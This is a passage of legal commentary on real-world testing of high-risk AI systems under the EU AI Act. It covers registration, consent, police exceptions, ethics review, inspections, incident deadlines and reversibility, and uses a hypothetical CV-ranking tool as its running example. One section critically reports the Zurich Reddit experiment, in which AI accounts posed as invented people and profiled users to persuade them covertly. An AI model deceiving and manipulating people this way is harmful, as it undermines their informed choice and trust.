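Separate rules apply to some sensitive areas, as the European Commission's *Article 49* page sets out:

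| Test | Register | Items entered | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV ranking and most other Annex III uses | EU database | All five | Market surveillance authorities and the Commission, plus the public if the provider agrees |
| Policing, migration, asylum and border control | Secure section of the EU database | All except the summary of the plan | The Commission and the national authorities responsible for these areas |
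| Critical infrastructure, such as the water supply | National register | Not specified | Not specified |

For a police test, the entry must identify the system and those involved but need not describe how the test works. The approving authority has the full plan but may not have read it, because its silence counts as approval. Some law-enforcement tests can also go ahead without the subjects' consent. A test of software that helps police judge the reliability of evidence could therefore begin without anyone outside the project having looked at how it will work.

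Registering a test may also be difficult in practice. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Commission's trial website for the database, a provider needs a copy of the EU declaration of conformity to register a high-risk system. A provider draws up that declaration after showing that the system meets the requirements, so a CV tool still under test cannot have one. The instructions cover released systems and do not explain how to register a test. Since registration is one of the conditions for legal protection, the firm should get the authority to confirm in writing what the firm must do.

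### The representative, the data and the employers

A firm that is not established in the EU must appoint a legal representative who is. The representative does not have to be in Ireland or Italy.

The firm may send data from the test outside the EU only with the safeguards that EU law requires. If engineers in Canada want to use applicants' data to find out why the tool ranked certain people last, the firm needs one of the usual legal grounds for transferring personal data. According to recital 141, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces beneath the original text of Article 60, non-personal data also need appropriate safeguards, and this could include anonymous error logs.

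The firm must tell the employers everything about the test that is relevant to their decision to take part. If the tool had marked down applicants with career breaks in a laboratory trial, for example, the firm would have to disclose that. It must also give employers the instructions for use described in Article 13. That article's general duties don't apply to hiring systems until December 2027, so until then the Act gives employers in a test a right to instructions that ordinary buyers of the same tool lack.

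Finally, the firm and each employer must conclude an agreement setting out their roles and responsibilities. Article 60 specifies little else about its contents. For the CV tool, the parties would at least have to settle who asks applicants for consent, who handles withdrawals, who compares the interview rates each week and who can order recruiters to stop using the rankings. The last point needs some care because, if the supermarket is short of staff at Christmas, its managers may not want to give up a tool that saves time, even if the firm has seen a worrying result.

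### Medical devices, toys and lifts

The Omnibus extended Article 60 to Section A of Annex I, which now contains eleven product laws, including those on medical devices, toys and lifts.

The extension is of limited benefit to the maker of tumour-detection software. It leaves other law on testing such products unchanged, so a trial on patients must still satisfy the medical-device rules, and Article 60 adds another approval to whatever those rules require. In return, the maker has assurance that the trial does not count as release under the AI Act.

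Lawmakers also failed to adapt the registration rules. Only tests in the sensitive areas above are exempt from ordinary registration, so the maker of the tumour software must register its trial. But the title of Annex IX still refers only to systems listed in Annex III, and Article 71 still describes a database for those systems. According to the Commission's trial website, too, only Annex III systems need to register. The sensible interpretation is that the maker should submit the same five items, but the database may have no form for them.

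### Article 60a: vehicles, aircraft and machinery

Section B products, such as cars, aircraft and industrial machinery, come under Article 60a, which lets each member state decide whether to allow tests. A state that allows them must adopt a framework, alone or with other states, and notify the Commission before putting it into effect. In a country without a framework, a carmaker can do only the testing that vehicle law already allows.

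The stated aim of these tests is to check a system against Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements will apply to Section B products only through the sectoral laws, so a carmaker could test an automatic braking system against rules that will apply to it only later and in another form.

Article 60a borrows most of its conditions from Article 60:

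| Condition in Article 60 | Under Article 60a |
|---|---|
| Testing before release, alone or with deployers: (2) | Kept |
| Any ethical review that other law requires: (3) | Kept |
| Submission of a plan to the authority: (4)(a) | Dropped, replaced by a plan agreed with the authority |
| Approval, including tacit approval: (4)(b) | Dropped, replaced by the same agreement |
| Registration: (4)(c) | Dropped |
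| EU establishment or representative: (4)(d) | Kept |
| Safeguards for data transfers: (4)(e) | Kept |
| Six-month limit, with one extension: (4)(f) | Kept |
| Protection of vulnerable subjects: (4)(g) | Kept |
| Information for deployers and an agreement with them: (4)(h) | Kept |
| Informed consent: (4)(i) | Kept |
| Oversight by qualified people: (4)(j) | Kept |
| Outputs that people can reverse and disregard: (4)(k) | Dropped |
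| Withdrawal, inspections, incident reports, notice of the outcome and liability: (5) to (9) | Kept |

A framework must also provide for effective governance and accountability and ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. These requirements are broad enough that a member state could use them to restore conditions missing from the list, including reversibility.

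Article 60a has stricter approval rules than Article 60. The carmaker and the authority must agree on the plan, and the authority's silence probably doesn't count as agreement. Testing a braking system therefore requires explicit approval, which seems right for a test on public roads.

The relationship with sectoral law is less clear. A test must comply with the applicable sectoral rules, but under the next sentence of the provision, those rules do not affect Article 60a "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". A carmaker could argue that this lets it set aside any vehicle rule that obstructs a test. An authority could answer that the sentence only stops sectoral law from blocking such tests altogether. Each country will have to settle the point in its national framework, and two countries may well settle it differently.

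Dropping registration makes such differences harder to notice. The Commission will know which countries have adopted a framework, but Article 60a does not require anyone to tell it about individual tests. If a carmaker tests the same braking system in three countries and ends one of the trials early, the authorities in the other two will not learn this from an EU register.

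## Consent: who must agree, and who is left out

Applicants to the supermarket, the insurer or the logistics company must agree to take part in the test before the CV tool ranks them. The AI Act does not require their consent once the tool is on sale, so in this respect they are better protected during the test.

### What the firm must tell applicants

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* reproduces the list of information that subjects must receive beforehand. For the CV tool, the notice might read as follows:

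| Required information | What an applicant might read |
|---|---|
| Nature and objectives of the test, and possible inconvenience | We are testing software that ranks CVs, to measure its accuracy and its treatment of older applicants. Our answer may take two days longer than usual. |
| Conditions of the test, and how long the person takes part | A recruiter will see your rank before choosing whom to interview. Your part ends when we fill the vacancy. |
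| Rights to refuse and to withdraw | You can refuse now or leave later, without giving a reason and without any disadvantage. |
| How to have an output reversed or disregarded | Write to this address and a recruiter will read your CV again without the ranking. |
| Identification number and contact details | The number of the test, and the firm's email address. |

The firm must date and document the consent and give the applicant a copy. Article 61 does not mention a signature, so a ticked box and a confirmation email would probably be enough. A clause in the supermarket's general terms would not be enough, because Article 3(59) requires consent to be specific to "a particular testing".

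Article 61 mentions "inconvenience" but not risk, which is an odd omission when a test could keep somebody from getting a job. The definition of informed consent in Article 3(59) fills this gap by requiring that subjects know about every aspect of the test relevant to their decision. If the tool marked people down for career breaks during laboratory testing, the firm has to tell the applicants as well as the employers.

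Letting people refuse without penalty takes planning. Suppose 100 people apply for warehouse work and 60 of them agree to take part in a test of an AI system that ranks CVs. The recruiter gets 60 ranked CVs and 40 unranked ones. If the recruiter starts with the ranked CVs and fills all ten interview slots from them, the other 40 applicants are penalised for refusing. The firm running the test could reserve six slots for the ranked group and four for the unranked group, but it needs to agree this with the employer before the test starts.

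### Withdrawal and deletion

An applicant can withdraw at any time and ask the firm to delete their personal data immediately and permanently. Under Article 60(5), withdrawal does not affect what has already been done. If the supermarket rejected an applicant on Monday partly because of a low rank, withdrawing on Tuesday does not reopen the decision. The applicant has to ask the supermarket separately to disregard the ranking.

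A CV is easy to delete if it is only in a database. But if the firm has already used it to adjust the tool, deleting the file does not remove its influence on the model. The safest course is to keep subjects' data out of training until the test is over.

Deletion can also destroy evidence, because people who have just had a bad result have the most reason to leave. Under the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014, which governs tests of medicines, a patient may leave a trial at any time, but the researchers may keep using data they collected with consent before then. The AI Act gives the subject more control, but this weakens the results somewhat. The firm can reduce this effect by keeping anonymous totals, such as the number of people over 55 whom the tool ranked in the bottom half.

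### Why data-protection consent is not enough

Consent to a test is "distinct from, and without prejudice to" consent under data-protection law, according to recital 141, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The firm running the test therefore needs both the applicant's agreement to take part and a legal basis for processing the applicant's data. Consent is one of six legal bases under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so the firm might rely on another, such as its legitimate interests.

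Data-protection law governs what the firm does with an applicant's CV, while consent to the test concerns whether an unfinished tool is allowed to affect the applicant's chances. For example, the Omnibus's new Article 4a, in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, lets providers of high-risk systems process data such as ethnic origin when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The firm may not need applicants' data-protection consent for such a check, but it still needs their agreement to be in the test.

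Sandboxes do not remove the need for a legal basis either. In its comments on the draft sandbox rules, the EDPS (2026), the data-protection supervisor for the EU institutions, asked the Commission to state in a recital that projects outside the scope of Article 59 still need a valid basis. The recitals of the final rules do not include this statement, but data-protection law still requires a valid basis.

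### Age and disability

Article 60(4)(g) requires "appropriate" protection for subjects who are vulnerable because of their age or disability, and leaves the details to the firm and the authority. For the CV tool, this protection could mean providing a notice that works with a screen reader and someone to phone with questions. A test of exam-marking software on fourteen-year-olds would need much more protection. The Act refers to a subject's legal representative but does not set an age at which children can consent for themselves, so national law will have to set it.

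The provision does not mention poverty or dependence, although Article 5 prohibits certain systems that exploit a person's "specific social or economic situation". An unemployed job applicant therefore gets no special protection in a test and must rely on the general rule that consent be freely given.

### Does a sandbox test need consent?

Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) records that the European Commission adopted the sandbox procedure on 10 November 2026 as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487. The regulation's recitals now extend the procedure to any sandbox the AI Office sets up. The recital on real-world testing does not mention subjects' consent, and neither did the Commission's draft articles, so the rules on who must consent have to come from the Act.

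The Act is unclear on whether a real-world test inside a sandbox requires consent. *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act* (2026) describes sandboxes and real-world testing as two instruments with a complex relationship, and consent is an example. Several provisions suggest that a sandbox test does not need it. The titles of Articles 60 and 61 both refer to testing "outside AI regulatory sandboxes". Under Article 58(4), the authority and the participants agree the terms and safeguards of a sandbox test. Under Article 3(57), a test must meet the conditions of Article 57 "or" Article 60.

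Article 76(2) supports the opposite reading and is more specific. When a test takes place in a sandbox, market surveillance authorities "shall verify the compliance with Article 60". They may waive two of its conditions, the time limit in point (f) and the protection of vulnerable subjects in point (g). There would be nothing to verify or waive if Article 60 did not apply in sandboxes. The authorities may not waive point (i), which requires consent in accordance with Article 61.

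The better reading is therefore that sandbox tests need consent, and that Article 58(4) lets the authority add safeguards but not waive the consent requirement. This reading has two strange results. First, an authority may waive the special protection of children but not the consent of adults, although it would still have to agree appropriate safeguards for the children under Article 58(4). Second, because Article 76(2) refers to "AI systems" and not only high-risk ones, even a system that is not high-risk may need subjects' consent in a sandbox, although its provider could release it to the public without anyone's consent.

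### Who counts as a subject

A subject is a natural person who "participates" in a test, but the Act does not define participation. On a narrow reading, participants are the people the firm has enrolled. That makes the rule circular, because a firm could avoid needing someone's consent by not asking for it. On a broad reading, participants are all the people the test affects, which would include applicants competing against someone the tool ranked too high.

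The policing exception, which allows some tests to go ahead without consent, counts against the narrow reading. It protects "the subjects" of those tests from negative effects, so a person can be a subject without enrolling or even knowing about the test. The Act's wording also counts against the broad reading, because lawmakers used the term "affected persons" elsewhere but not here. A sensible compromise would be to treat people as subjects if they use the system for the test or if it produces an output about them.

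Under that approach, the applicant is clearly a subject. The recruiter is also a subject, because the firm wants to measure the recruiter's reactions to the ranking as well. Recruiters may find it hard to refuse an employer's request. A former manager named as a referee on the CV is not a subject unless the tool also scores referees. A passer-by whose face a camera compares with a watchlist is a subject even if the comparison finds no match, because that result is also an output.

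Consent is hardest to handle for people whom a user mentions in a chat. Suppose a city tests a chatbot that assesses benefit claims, and a claimant types that her sister pays half the rent. The sister has not agreed to the test and will probably never hear of it. If the chatbot only calculates the claimant's benefit, the sister has rights under data-protection law but is probably not a subject of the test. If it flags the sister for undeclared income, it has produced an output about her, and the city should have obtained her consent first. But the city cannot ask her beforehand, because it does not know she exists until the claimant mentions her. The practical solution is to prevent the chatbot from assessing anyone except the claimant. The same problem arises when companies experiment on users of their general-purpose chatbots, because those users often mention other people.

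### Volunteers on the watchlist, everyone on camera

Germany's Federal Police tested face recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station from August 2017 to July 2018. About 300 regular travellers volunteered for the first phase and about 200 for the second. They supplied photographs for a watchlist and carried small transmitters so the police could check whether the software had recognised them. Signs marked the test area, and people who did not want to take part could use other doors. But to find the volunteers, the software had to scan every face in the area, including those of bystanders who had not volunteered.

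Even the volunteers' consent was questionable. The privacy group Digitalcourage found that the transmitters could record more than the police had told the volunteers. The federal data protection commissioner called for the police to suspend the trial, but they continued it.

The interior ministry reported that the systems recognised volunteers more than 80% of the time and raised false alarms in fewer than 0.1% of cases. At a station with about 90,000 travellers a day, that rate would mean up to 90 false alarms daily, nearly all about people who had not volunteered. These alarms had no consequences in the trial because the watchlist contained only volunteers and no officer stopped anyone.

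London's Metropolitan Police held ten trials of live face recognition in public places between 2016 and 2019, and stopped people during them. Its watchlists included people wanted by the police or the courts. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the trials and published an independent review in 2019. Of the 42 matches they could assess, they could confirm that eight were correct. The police disputed the review's conclusions and preferred to measure errors against all the faces scanned, which gives a far lower error rate.

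The police relied on signs and leaflets to inform the public. Fussey and Murray objected that this did not amount to informed consent, partly because officers could treat avoiding the cameras as suspicious, so people could not refuse without risking police attention. At one trial in Romford, east London, officers stopped a man who had covered his face and, after an argument, fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour.

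### Testing on people who do not know

Article 60(4)(i) allows a policing system to be tested without the subjects' consent only if asking for consent would prevent the test. The test and its outcome must also have no negative effect on the subjects, and their personal data must be deleted afterwards.

The exception covers only law enforcement, including work that others do on behalf of the police. An immigration office testing software on ordinary visa applications would need the applicants' consent. Under the first condition, seeking consent must make the test impossible, not just slower or more expensive. For example, a police force could ask witnesses for permission to run their statements through new software and would have a usable test even if half of them refused, but it could not ask everyone who crosses a station concourse.

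The second condition is much harder to satisfy. The obvious way to meet it is to run the software without showing its output to any officer. The Südkreuz trial came close to this, and nobody there was delayed or detained because of a false match. But in 2019 an English court held, in a case about face recognition in South Wales, that scanning affected people's right to private life even when the police deleted the data almost at once. If that alone counts as a negative effect, the exception can never apply, so lawmakers presumably had more tangible harm in mind.

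A silent test hides alerts from officers, so it also cannot measure what they do after an alert, which caused much of the trouble in London. Once officers act on the output, the test no longer meets the exception's condition, because a person stopped by mistake has suffered a negative effect. On a literal reading, so has a wanted person whom the software correctly identified. A force that wants to make arrests during a test therefore cannot use this exception.

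Other effects are less visible. Suppose a police force tests software that ranks burglary reports by how likely officers are to solve them, and officers visit the top ones first. People at the bottom of the list wait longer. They don't know why, so they cannot complain about the software, withdraw from the test or ask for a reversal. Only those running the test are in a position to notice the harm. Article 59 sets a similar condition, that processing must not lead to decisions affecting people. WilmerHale calls it "particularly challenging", even though developers under Article 59 are only reusing existing data.

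The third condition, deletion of the data, makes the second, "no negative effect", harder to enforce. Once the police have deleted the data, a subject who later suspects harm cannot use it as evidence. An independent check before deletion would help, as would notifying subjects afterwards. German law already requires notification after many forms of covert surveillance, once it no longer endangers the investigation. Article 60 requires neither a check nor notification. "No negative effect" is therefore a realistic promise for a silent test with an independent check, but not for a test in which officers act on the software's output.

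Before relying on the law-enforcement exception from consent, a police force must also comply with the Act's prohibitions. Live face recognition in public places for law enforcement is lawful only for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted person, and generally needs prior authorisation. Recognising volunteers' faces among passers-by, as in the Südkreuz trial, is not one of those purposes. A force repeating that trial today would have to argue that a pure test is not use "for the purposes of law enforcement", but then it could hardly claim the exception.

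### Who reviews the ethics

A clinical trial of a medicine in the EU cannot start without ethical review, and a negative opinion from the ethics committee can stop it. The rules for standalone tests do not themselves require ethical review, although the maker of the tumour-detection software will normally need one under medical-device law if it studies the software on patients.

| | Clinical trial of a medicine | Standalone test under Article 60 |
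|---|---|---|
| Ethical review | Always | Only if another law requires it |
| How subjects learn about the test | In an interview and in writing | In any clear and understandable form |
| Risks | Named in the list of required information | Covered only by the general definition of consent |
| Time to think | "Adequate time" | No rule |
| Information about compensation for harm | Required | Not on the list |

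Some difference between the rules for medicines and those for a CV-screening tool is justified, because medicines can kill people and a CV-screening tool usually cannot. The difference is harder to justify for the policing exception, because a test most needs an outsider's opinion when the people being tested do not know about it.

A committee can still make a bad decision. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with several million members. Their AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments under invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, they first used another model to guess the recipient's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts. The researchers told the forum's moderators only afterwards. They had also told the model,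 falsely, that the users had given informed consent.

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The case is a reason to give such committees the power to refuse permission, as they can for clinical trials.

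The researchers had a scientific reason for secrecy, because people who know they are arguing with a machine may react differently. Their draft reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as the human baseline, and a test with consent might have produced a different figure. Article 60 would not have governed this study, which took place before the article applied and probably did not involve a high-risk use. But for high-risk systems outside policing, the article makes no exception for tests whose results would be distorted by asking for consent. Lawmakers accepted that some tests will be less realistic as a result, and the Zurich study suggests they were right.

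### Can people in a weak position say no?

Job applicants may well suspect that refusing will make them look difficult. Employees have even more reason to agree when their manager proposes to test software that monitors their work. Data-protection authorities in the EU have long doubted that employees can freely consent to their employer's use of their data, and the GDPR's preamble expresses the same doubt about citizens dealing with public authorities. The AI Act allows testing in employment and public benefits, but if its requirement that consent be "freely given" is equally strict, many of those tests would be unlawful.

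A common proposal for making refusal safe is to have an outside body collect the answers, so that managers never learn who refused, and to involve the works council. This works for monitoring software if the outside body also removes names from the results. It works less well for CV ranking, because the recruiter can see which CVs have no rank.

Delays can also pressure people to consent. Suppose a benefits office decides claims in two days with the software and in three weeks without it. A claimant who needs the money for rent could not realistically refuse the test, despite having the right to. The office would have to process both groups at the same speed during the test. It would lose the time savings that made the software attractive, but otherwise "freely given" would mean very little. The clinical trials rules are more explicit. Under their preamble, investigators should consider whether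 a person is disadvantaged or depends on an institution or superior.

### Agreeing to unknown risks

Firms test an AI system partly because nobody knows how it will behave with real people, so they cannot fully inform their test subjects. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) applies the Collingridge dilemma to AI: when a technology is easy to change, its harms are hard to foresee, and by the time they are apparent, change is expensive. The paper counts real-world testing among the AI Act's ways of dealing with this dilemma. Such testing does help society learn about harms earlier, but it exposes the subjects to the risk of those harms.

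Medicine has the same problem, and patients still take part in first trials of new drugs. They can make a reasonable choice if researchers are honest about how little they know. The CV firm could likewise tell applicants that the tool is unfinished, describe the errors it made in the laboratory and admit that others are likely.

Renewed consent is the best addition for tests in which people take part for months. If the weekly checks show that monitoring software penalises part-time staff, the firm should tell everyone still in the test and ask for their consent again. Article 60 has no express rule on this, but it is hard to call consent informed when the firm knows the information behind it is out of date. Renewal does little for job applicants, whose part may be over in a week. For them, the firm can only correct the notice for later applicants and contact earlier ones about reversing decisions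 about them.

An opt-out with independent oversight is the more promising model for crowds. The Clinical Trials Regulation permits something similar when researchers compare approved medicines by assigning whole groups, such as hospitals, to one or the other. Patients receive information and take part unless they object, but only if the trial adds little or no risk to normal treatment. A similar rule for AI could allow silent tests in stations if an ethics committee approves them and people have a convenient route around the cameras. This would protect people less than individual consent does, but more than the policing exception, which does not require the police to put up a sign.

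### The people who volunteer

Requiring consent also affects the results of a test, because people who agree differ from those who refuse. The Südkreuz volunteers were regular travellers willing to have the police recognise them, and probably did not behave like people trying to avoid the cameras. In the CV test, applicants who expect software to treat them badly may be the most likely to refuse.

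Uneven consent can noticeably lower the error rate that a test measures. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 2,000 of whom have had a career break, and the tool misjudges 10% of those with a break and 2% of the others. If everyone took part, it would make 360 errors, a rate of 3.6%. If only 30% of those with a break consent, compared with 60% of the others, the test includes 5,400 people and finds 156 errors, a rate of 2.9%. The rate is lower only because people with a break were less likely to take part. A larger test would not fix this if the same kinds of people kept refusing.

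If the firm knows the cause, it can correct for this by reporting the two groups separately or by giving the career-break group its true weight of 20% in the total. It cannot correct for a difference it has not recorded, such as an unusual way of describing one's experience. Data on the people who refused would help most, but collecting it for the test would defeat the purpose of their refusal. If the firm has a legal basis for using old applications, it can also run the tool on a complete set of them, since those applicants were never asked to take part in a test. If the tool makes many more errors there than in the live test, the volunteers were probably easier for it to assess.

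## Oversight during a test: inspection, reversal, stopping and liability

Consent deals with what people know before a test begins. Once the CV tool is ranking real applicants, their protection depends on who monitors the test, what the monitors can see and whether they can stop it.

### Who watches

Under Article 60(4)(j), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, both the firm and the employers must oversee the test through people who are qualified in the relevant field and have the capacity, training and authority for the task. Authority matters most in practice. A supermarket trainee who notices strange rankings but cannot tell recruiters to ignore them lacks the authority to oversee the test.

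The overseers will see different parts of the test. An engineer at the firm sees error rates for thousands of CVs but never watches a recruiter at work, while the supermarket's personnel manager watches recruiters every day but sees CVs from only one employer. They will miss a good deal unless they share what they see. None of them has to be independent, and they all work for organisations that want the test to succeed.

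The independent overseer is the market surveillance authority. Article 60(6) lets it demand information from the firm, carry out unannounced on-site or remote inspections, and check both the tool and the conduct of the test. The article names only providers in its power to demand information, but the evidence of how recruiters use the rankings is at the supermarket, so an inspector may have to go there to get it.

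Article 74(13), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lets inspectors see a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to assess conformity and other tests and audits have been exhausted or proved insufficient. For a CV tool, this restriction probably hinders inspectors little, because a trained model's behaviour depends mostly on numbers it learned from data. An inspector would learn more by submitting pairs of CVs and comparing the results.

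Article 60 sets no minimum number of inspections. Given how few staff some authorities have, many tests will probably finish without one.

### Changing or ending a test

An authority can intervene if anyone, including an applicant or a journalist, tells it about a serious incident, or if it has other grounds for thinking that the test does not meet the conditions of Articles 60 and 61. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 76*, it may then suspend or end the test, or require the firm and the employer to modify "any aspect" of it. For the CV tool, it could order the firm to hide the rankings from recruiters or to admit fewer applicants. It must give its reasons and explain how the firm can challenge the decision.

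The decision applies only in the authority's own country. If Ireland ends the test at the supermarket and the insurer, the Italian logistics company can carry on. Ireland must send its reasons to the Italian authority, which then makes its own decision. If the firm ends the Irish part of the test, Article 76 does not require anyone to tell Italy. Italian officials would have to notice the change in the firm's register entry.

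The Omnibus extended these powers to tests of cars, aircraft and machinery under Article 60a, but Article 2(2), which lists the only provisions that apply to such products, omits Article 76. The specific extension should prevail, since it would otherwise have no effect, but a carmaker ordered to stop a test could still argue in court that Article 76 does not apply. A country could avoid this dispute by repeating the powers in its own testing framework.

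### Stopping, and waiving limits, in a sandbox

Under Article 57(11), sandbox authorities may temporarily or permanently suspend the testing, or the firm's participation, if a significant risk cannot be effectively mitigated, and they must inform the AI Office. This threshold is higher than the one in Article 76, which does not require an authority to show that mitigation has failed. Market surveillance authorities also check sandbox tests against Article 60, so they can presumably use their Article 76 powers there too.

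Sandbox officials have better information than an outside inspector. The European Commission's 2025 draft of the sandbox rules had them keep records of each project and allowed them to ask participants for more information at any time. But if a test's safeguards fail, the officials may have advised the firm on them, which could make them slow to admit that the test should stop.

When an authority uses Article 76(2) to waive the time limit for a sandbox test, no other maximum replaces it. A full waiver also removes the rule that a test may last no longer than its objectives require, because that rule is in the same provision. The test's length is then limited only by the end date in the sandbox plan and the requirement that testing be temporary.

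An authority could therefore approve a sandbox trial of exam-marking software that follows fourteen-year-olds through two school years, while the same trial outside a sandbox would have to end within twelve months. The authority could also waive the special protection of those pupils, though not the need for consent. The Act gives no reason for allowing this second waiver. Perhaps lawmakers thought that a supervised project would have better safeguards. The sensible course is to waive the time limit when a question takes longer to answer, but keep the protection of vulnerable people because they need it more in a longer test.

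### A serious incident, day by day

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm, which Osborne Clarke reprints from Article 3(49):

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

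Suppose that on Monday 12 April 2027, two months into the CV test, the Irish insurer's personnel manager notices that the tool has put every woman with a gap for maternity leave in the bottom tenth. The insurer has interviewed none of them. The dates below follow from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* and from Article 60:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 April | The insurer becomes aware of the problem |
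| 13 April | The insurer tells the firm |
| At once | The firm mitigates the problem or suspends the test |
| 27 April at the latest | The firm reports to the Irish authority |
| 4 May at the latest, if the firm reported on 27 April | The authority takes appropriate measures and has informed the bodies that protect fundamental rights |
| No deadline | The firm notifies the authority of the final outcomes |

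The insurer's 24-hour deadline comes from the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which interprets a deployer's duty to inform the provider "immediately" as within 24 hours. That duty, in Article 26, does not apply to hiring systems until December 2027, so the firm should write the deadline into its agreement with each employer.

The firm must report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within fifteen days at most. It may send an incomplete report first. The limit is ten days if someone has died. It is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which broadly means one that harms people's shared interests in several member states.

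It is less certain that this counts as a serious incident. The European Commission's draft would require reports only of infringements that interfere significantly with fundamental rights "on a large scale". One of its examples, a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender, resembles this case. But tests are small by design, and the insurer may have turned away only a dozen women. If authorities measure scale in absolute numbers, a small test could discriminate against everyone in a group without producing a reportable incident. They should instead consider the share of the group affected and what would happen if the firm sold the tool.

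The draft guidance may still change. The Act required guidance by August 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, 2025), but none seems to have been published. Until then, a cautious company would report serious incidents.

The firm must begin mitigation at once, but before informing the authorities it must not carry out any investigation that alters the tool in a way that could obscure the causes. The European Commission counts software updates and changes to log files as such alterations. The firm's safest course is to stop showing rankings to recruiters, keep a copy of the tool and its logs, and repair the tool only after reporting.

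If the firm cannot mitigate the problem, it must either suspend the test until it can or end the test. If it ends the test for this reason, it must have a procedure for promptly recalling the tool, which here would mean disabling the employers' logins. Disabling the logins would not remove the rankings already in the employers' files, so the procedure should cover those too.

The authority acts within seven days of the report. If everyone uses the full time allowed, the authority responds 22 days after the insurer's discovery, a delay of nearly a fifth of a four-month test. Until then, applicants depend on the firm's own mitigation.

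Two groups of systems follow different reporting rules:

- For software that is a medical device, Article 73 limits reports to infringements of fundamental rights. If tumour-detection software misses a cancer during a trial, the injury goes through the medical-device reporting system.
- For systems that the AI Office supervises, the provider reports to the Office. Under the Omnibus, the Office passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based, which may not be where the test took place. As with approval, a careful provider would also tell the national authority where the test takes place.

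### The last notice, and who pays

When a test ends, Article 60(8) requires the firm to notify the authority of the "final outcomes". It does not define outcomes or require the firm to publish them, so a one-page letter saying that the tool performed well might be enough. The firm also does not have to tell the applicants, including the women whom the tool ranked last, what it found.

Article 60(9) makes the firm liable for damage under "applicable Union and national liability law". It does not create a separate right to compensation, so a victim's claim depends on those laws.

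The main EU law on liability for physical injury is the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers software and applies to products released after 9 December 2026. Victims need not prove negligence, but they must generally prove a defect, damage and a causal link. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that it did not place the product on the market or put it into service. A firm would have only a weak argument that a lawful test does neither, because under the AI Act's definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a*, a test is not release "within the meaning of this Regulation", so a court could decide otherwise under another law.

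The women in the insurer's test would have to rely on discrimination law instead, because the directive does not compensate discrimination or purely financial loss on its own. Under EU rules, once they establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. But the firm holds the best evidence, which is the comparison of interview rates.

Article 60 does not require insurance either. EU law on medicines requires member states to have a compensation system for clinical trials, through insurance or a similar arrangement. A start-up that harms people with a therapy app could go bankrupt before it pays them. An authority could ask about insurance before approving the plan, though it is unclear whether the authority could refuse approval for lack of insurance.

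### "Effectively reversed and disregarded"

Article 60(4)(k) requires that the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded". Disregarding an output means ignoring it before it has an effect. Reversing one means undoing it afterwards. How much protection this gives depends on the output:

| Output | Last chance to disregard it | What reversal may not repair |
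|---|---|---|
| Ranking of a CV | Before the recruiter chooses whom to interview | The lost job, once someone else has signed the contract |
| Refusal of a benefit | Before the office sends its decision | Rent arrears or an eviction while the claimant waited |
| A car's manoeuvre | A second or so, if the driver is alert | An injury |
| Payment by an AI agent | Before the bank executes it | Money that the recipient has already moved or spent |
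| Months of emotional advice | Separately for each message | A broken friendship, a resignation, dependence on the system |

The word "effectively" suggests that the firm should find the last moment at which a correction would put the person roughly where they would otherwise have been, and make sure that someone can check the output before then. If the rule concerned only the output itself, the firm could comply by deleting a rank from its database, which would not help an applicant who has lost the job. Requiring every effect to be reversible would rule out nearly all tests with real consequences.

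For the CV tool, that moment comes before the employer fills the vacancy. The employer could keep one interview slot open for applicants who ask for a review, and give their CVs to a recruiter who has not seen the ranking. It should also record how often recruiters depart from the tool's order. If recruiters have hundreds of CVs to get through and never depart from that order, they probably cannot effectively disregard it.

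A benefits office could let the software approve claims but have a caseworker confirm each refusal before it is sent. Mistaken approvals would still go through, and these are also hard to reverse. A claimant who has spent the money in good faith may be worse off repaying it than if the office had refused the claim.

An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human help. Most shopping agents fall outside Article 60 because they are not high-risk, but a city might run an Article 60 test of an agent that assesses and pays benefit claims. An instant transfer in euros reaches the recipient within ten seconds, so any useful check must come before the payment, perhaps as a one-day delay or a limit on what the agent can pay without approval. If the payment also triggers other actions, such as closing the claimant's file, the city needs a way to undo those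 too.

Point (k), which requires that a system's outputs can be reversed and disregarded, is hardest to meet for emotional advice. A companion chatbot will usually not be high-risk, but a therapy chatbot may count as a medical device and qualify for an Article 60 test. Suppose a woman talks to one about her marriage every evening for five months. She can ignore any single message, but the conversations together may have changed how she sees her husband, and there is no one message to reverse. Ending the test can also harm her if she has come to rely on the chatbot. An authority that read point (k) strictly would have to refuse such a test. An authority that approves one should at least require regular conversations with a clinician and a gradual handover at the end, which reduce the harm but don't make the advice reversible.

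### Why Article 60a leaves reversal out

The rule on reversal does not apply to tests of Section B products under Article 60a. The European Union's lawmakers give no reason in the recital on these tests, but the likely one is that a strict reversibility requirement could have made road tests impossible, because nobody can undo a swerve. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second.

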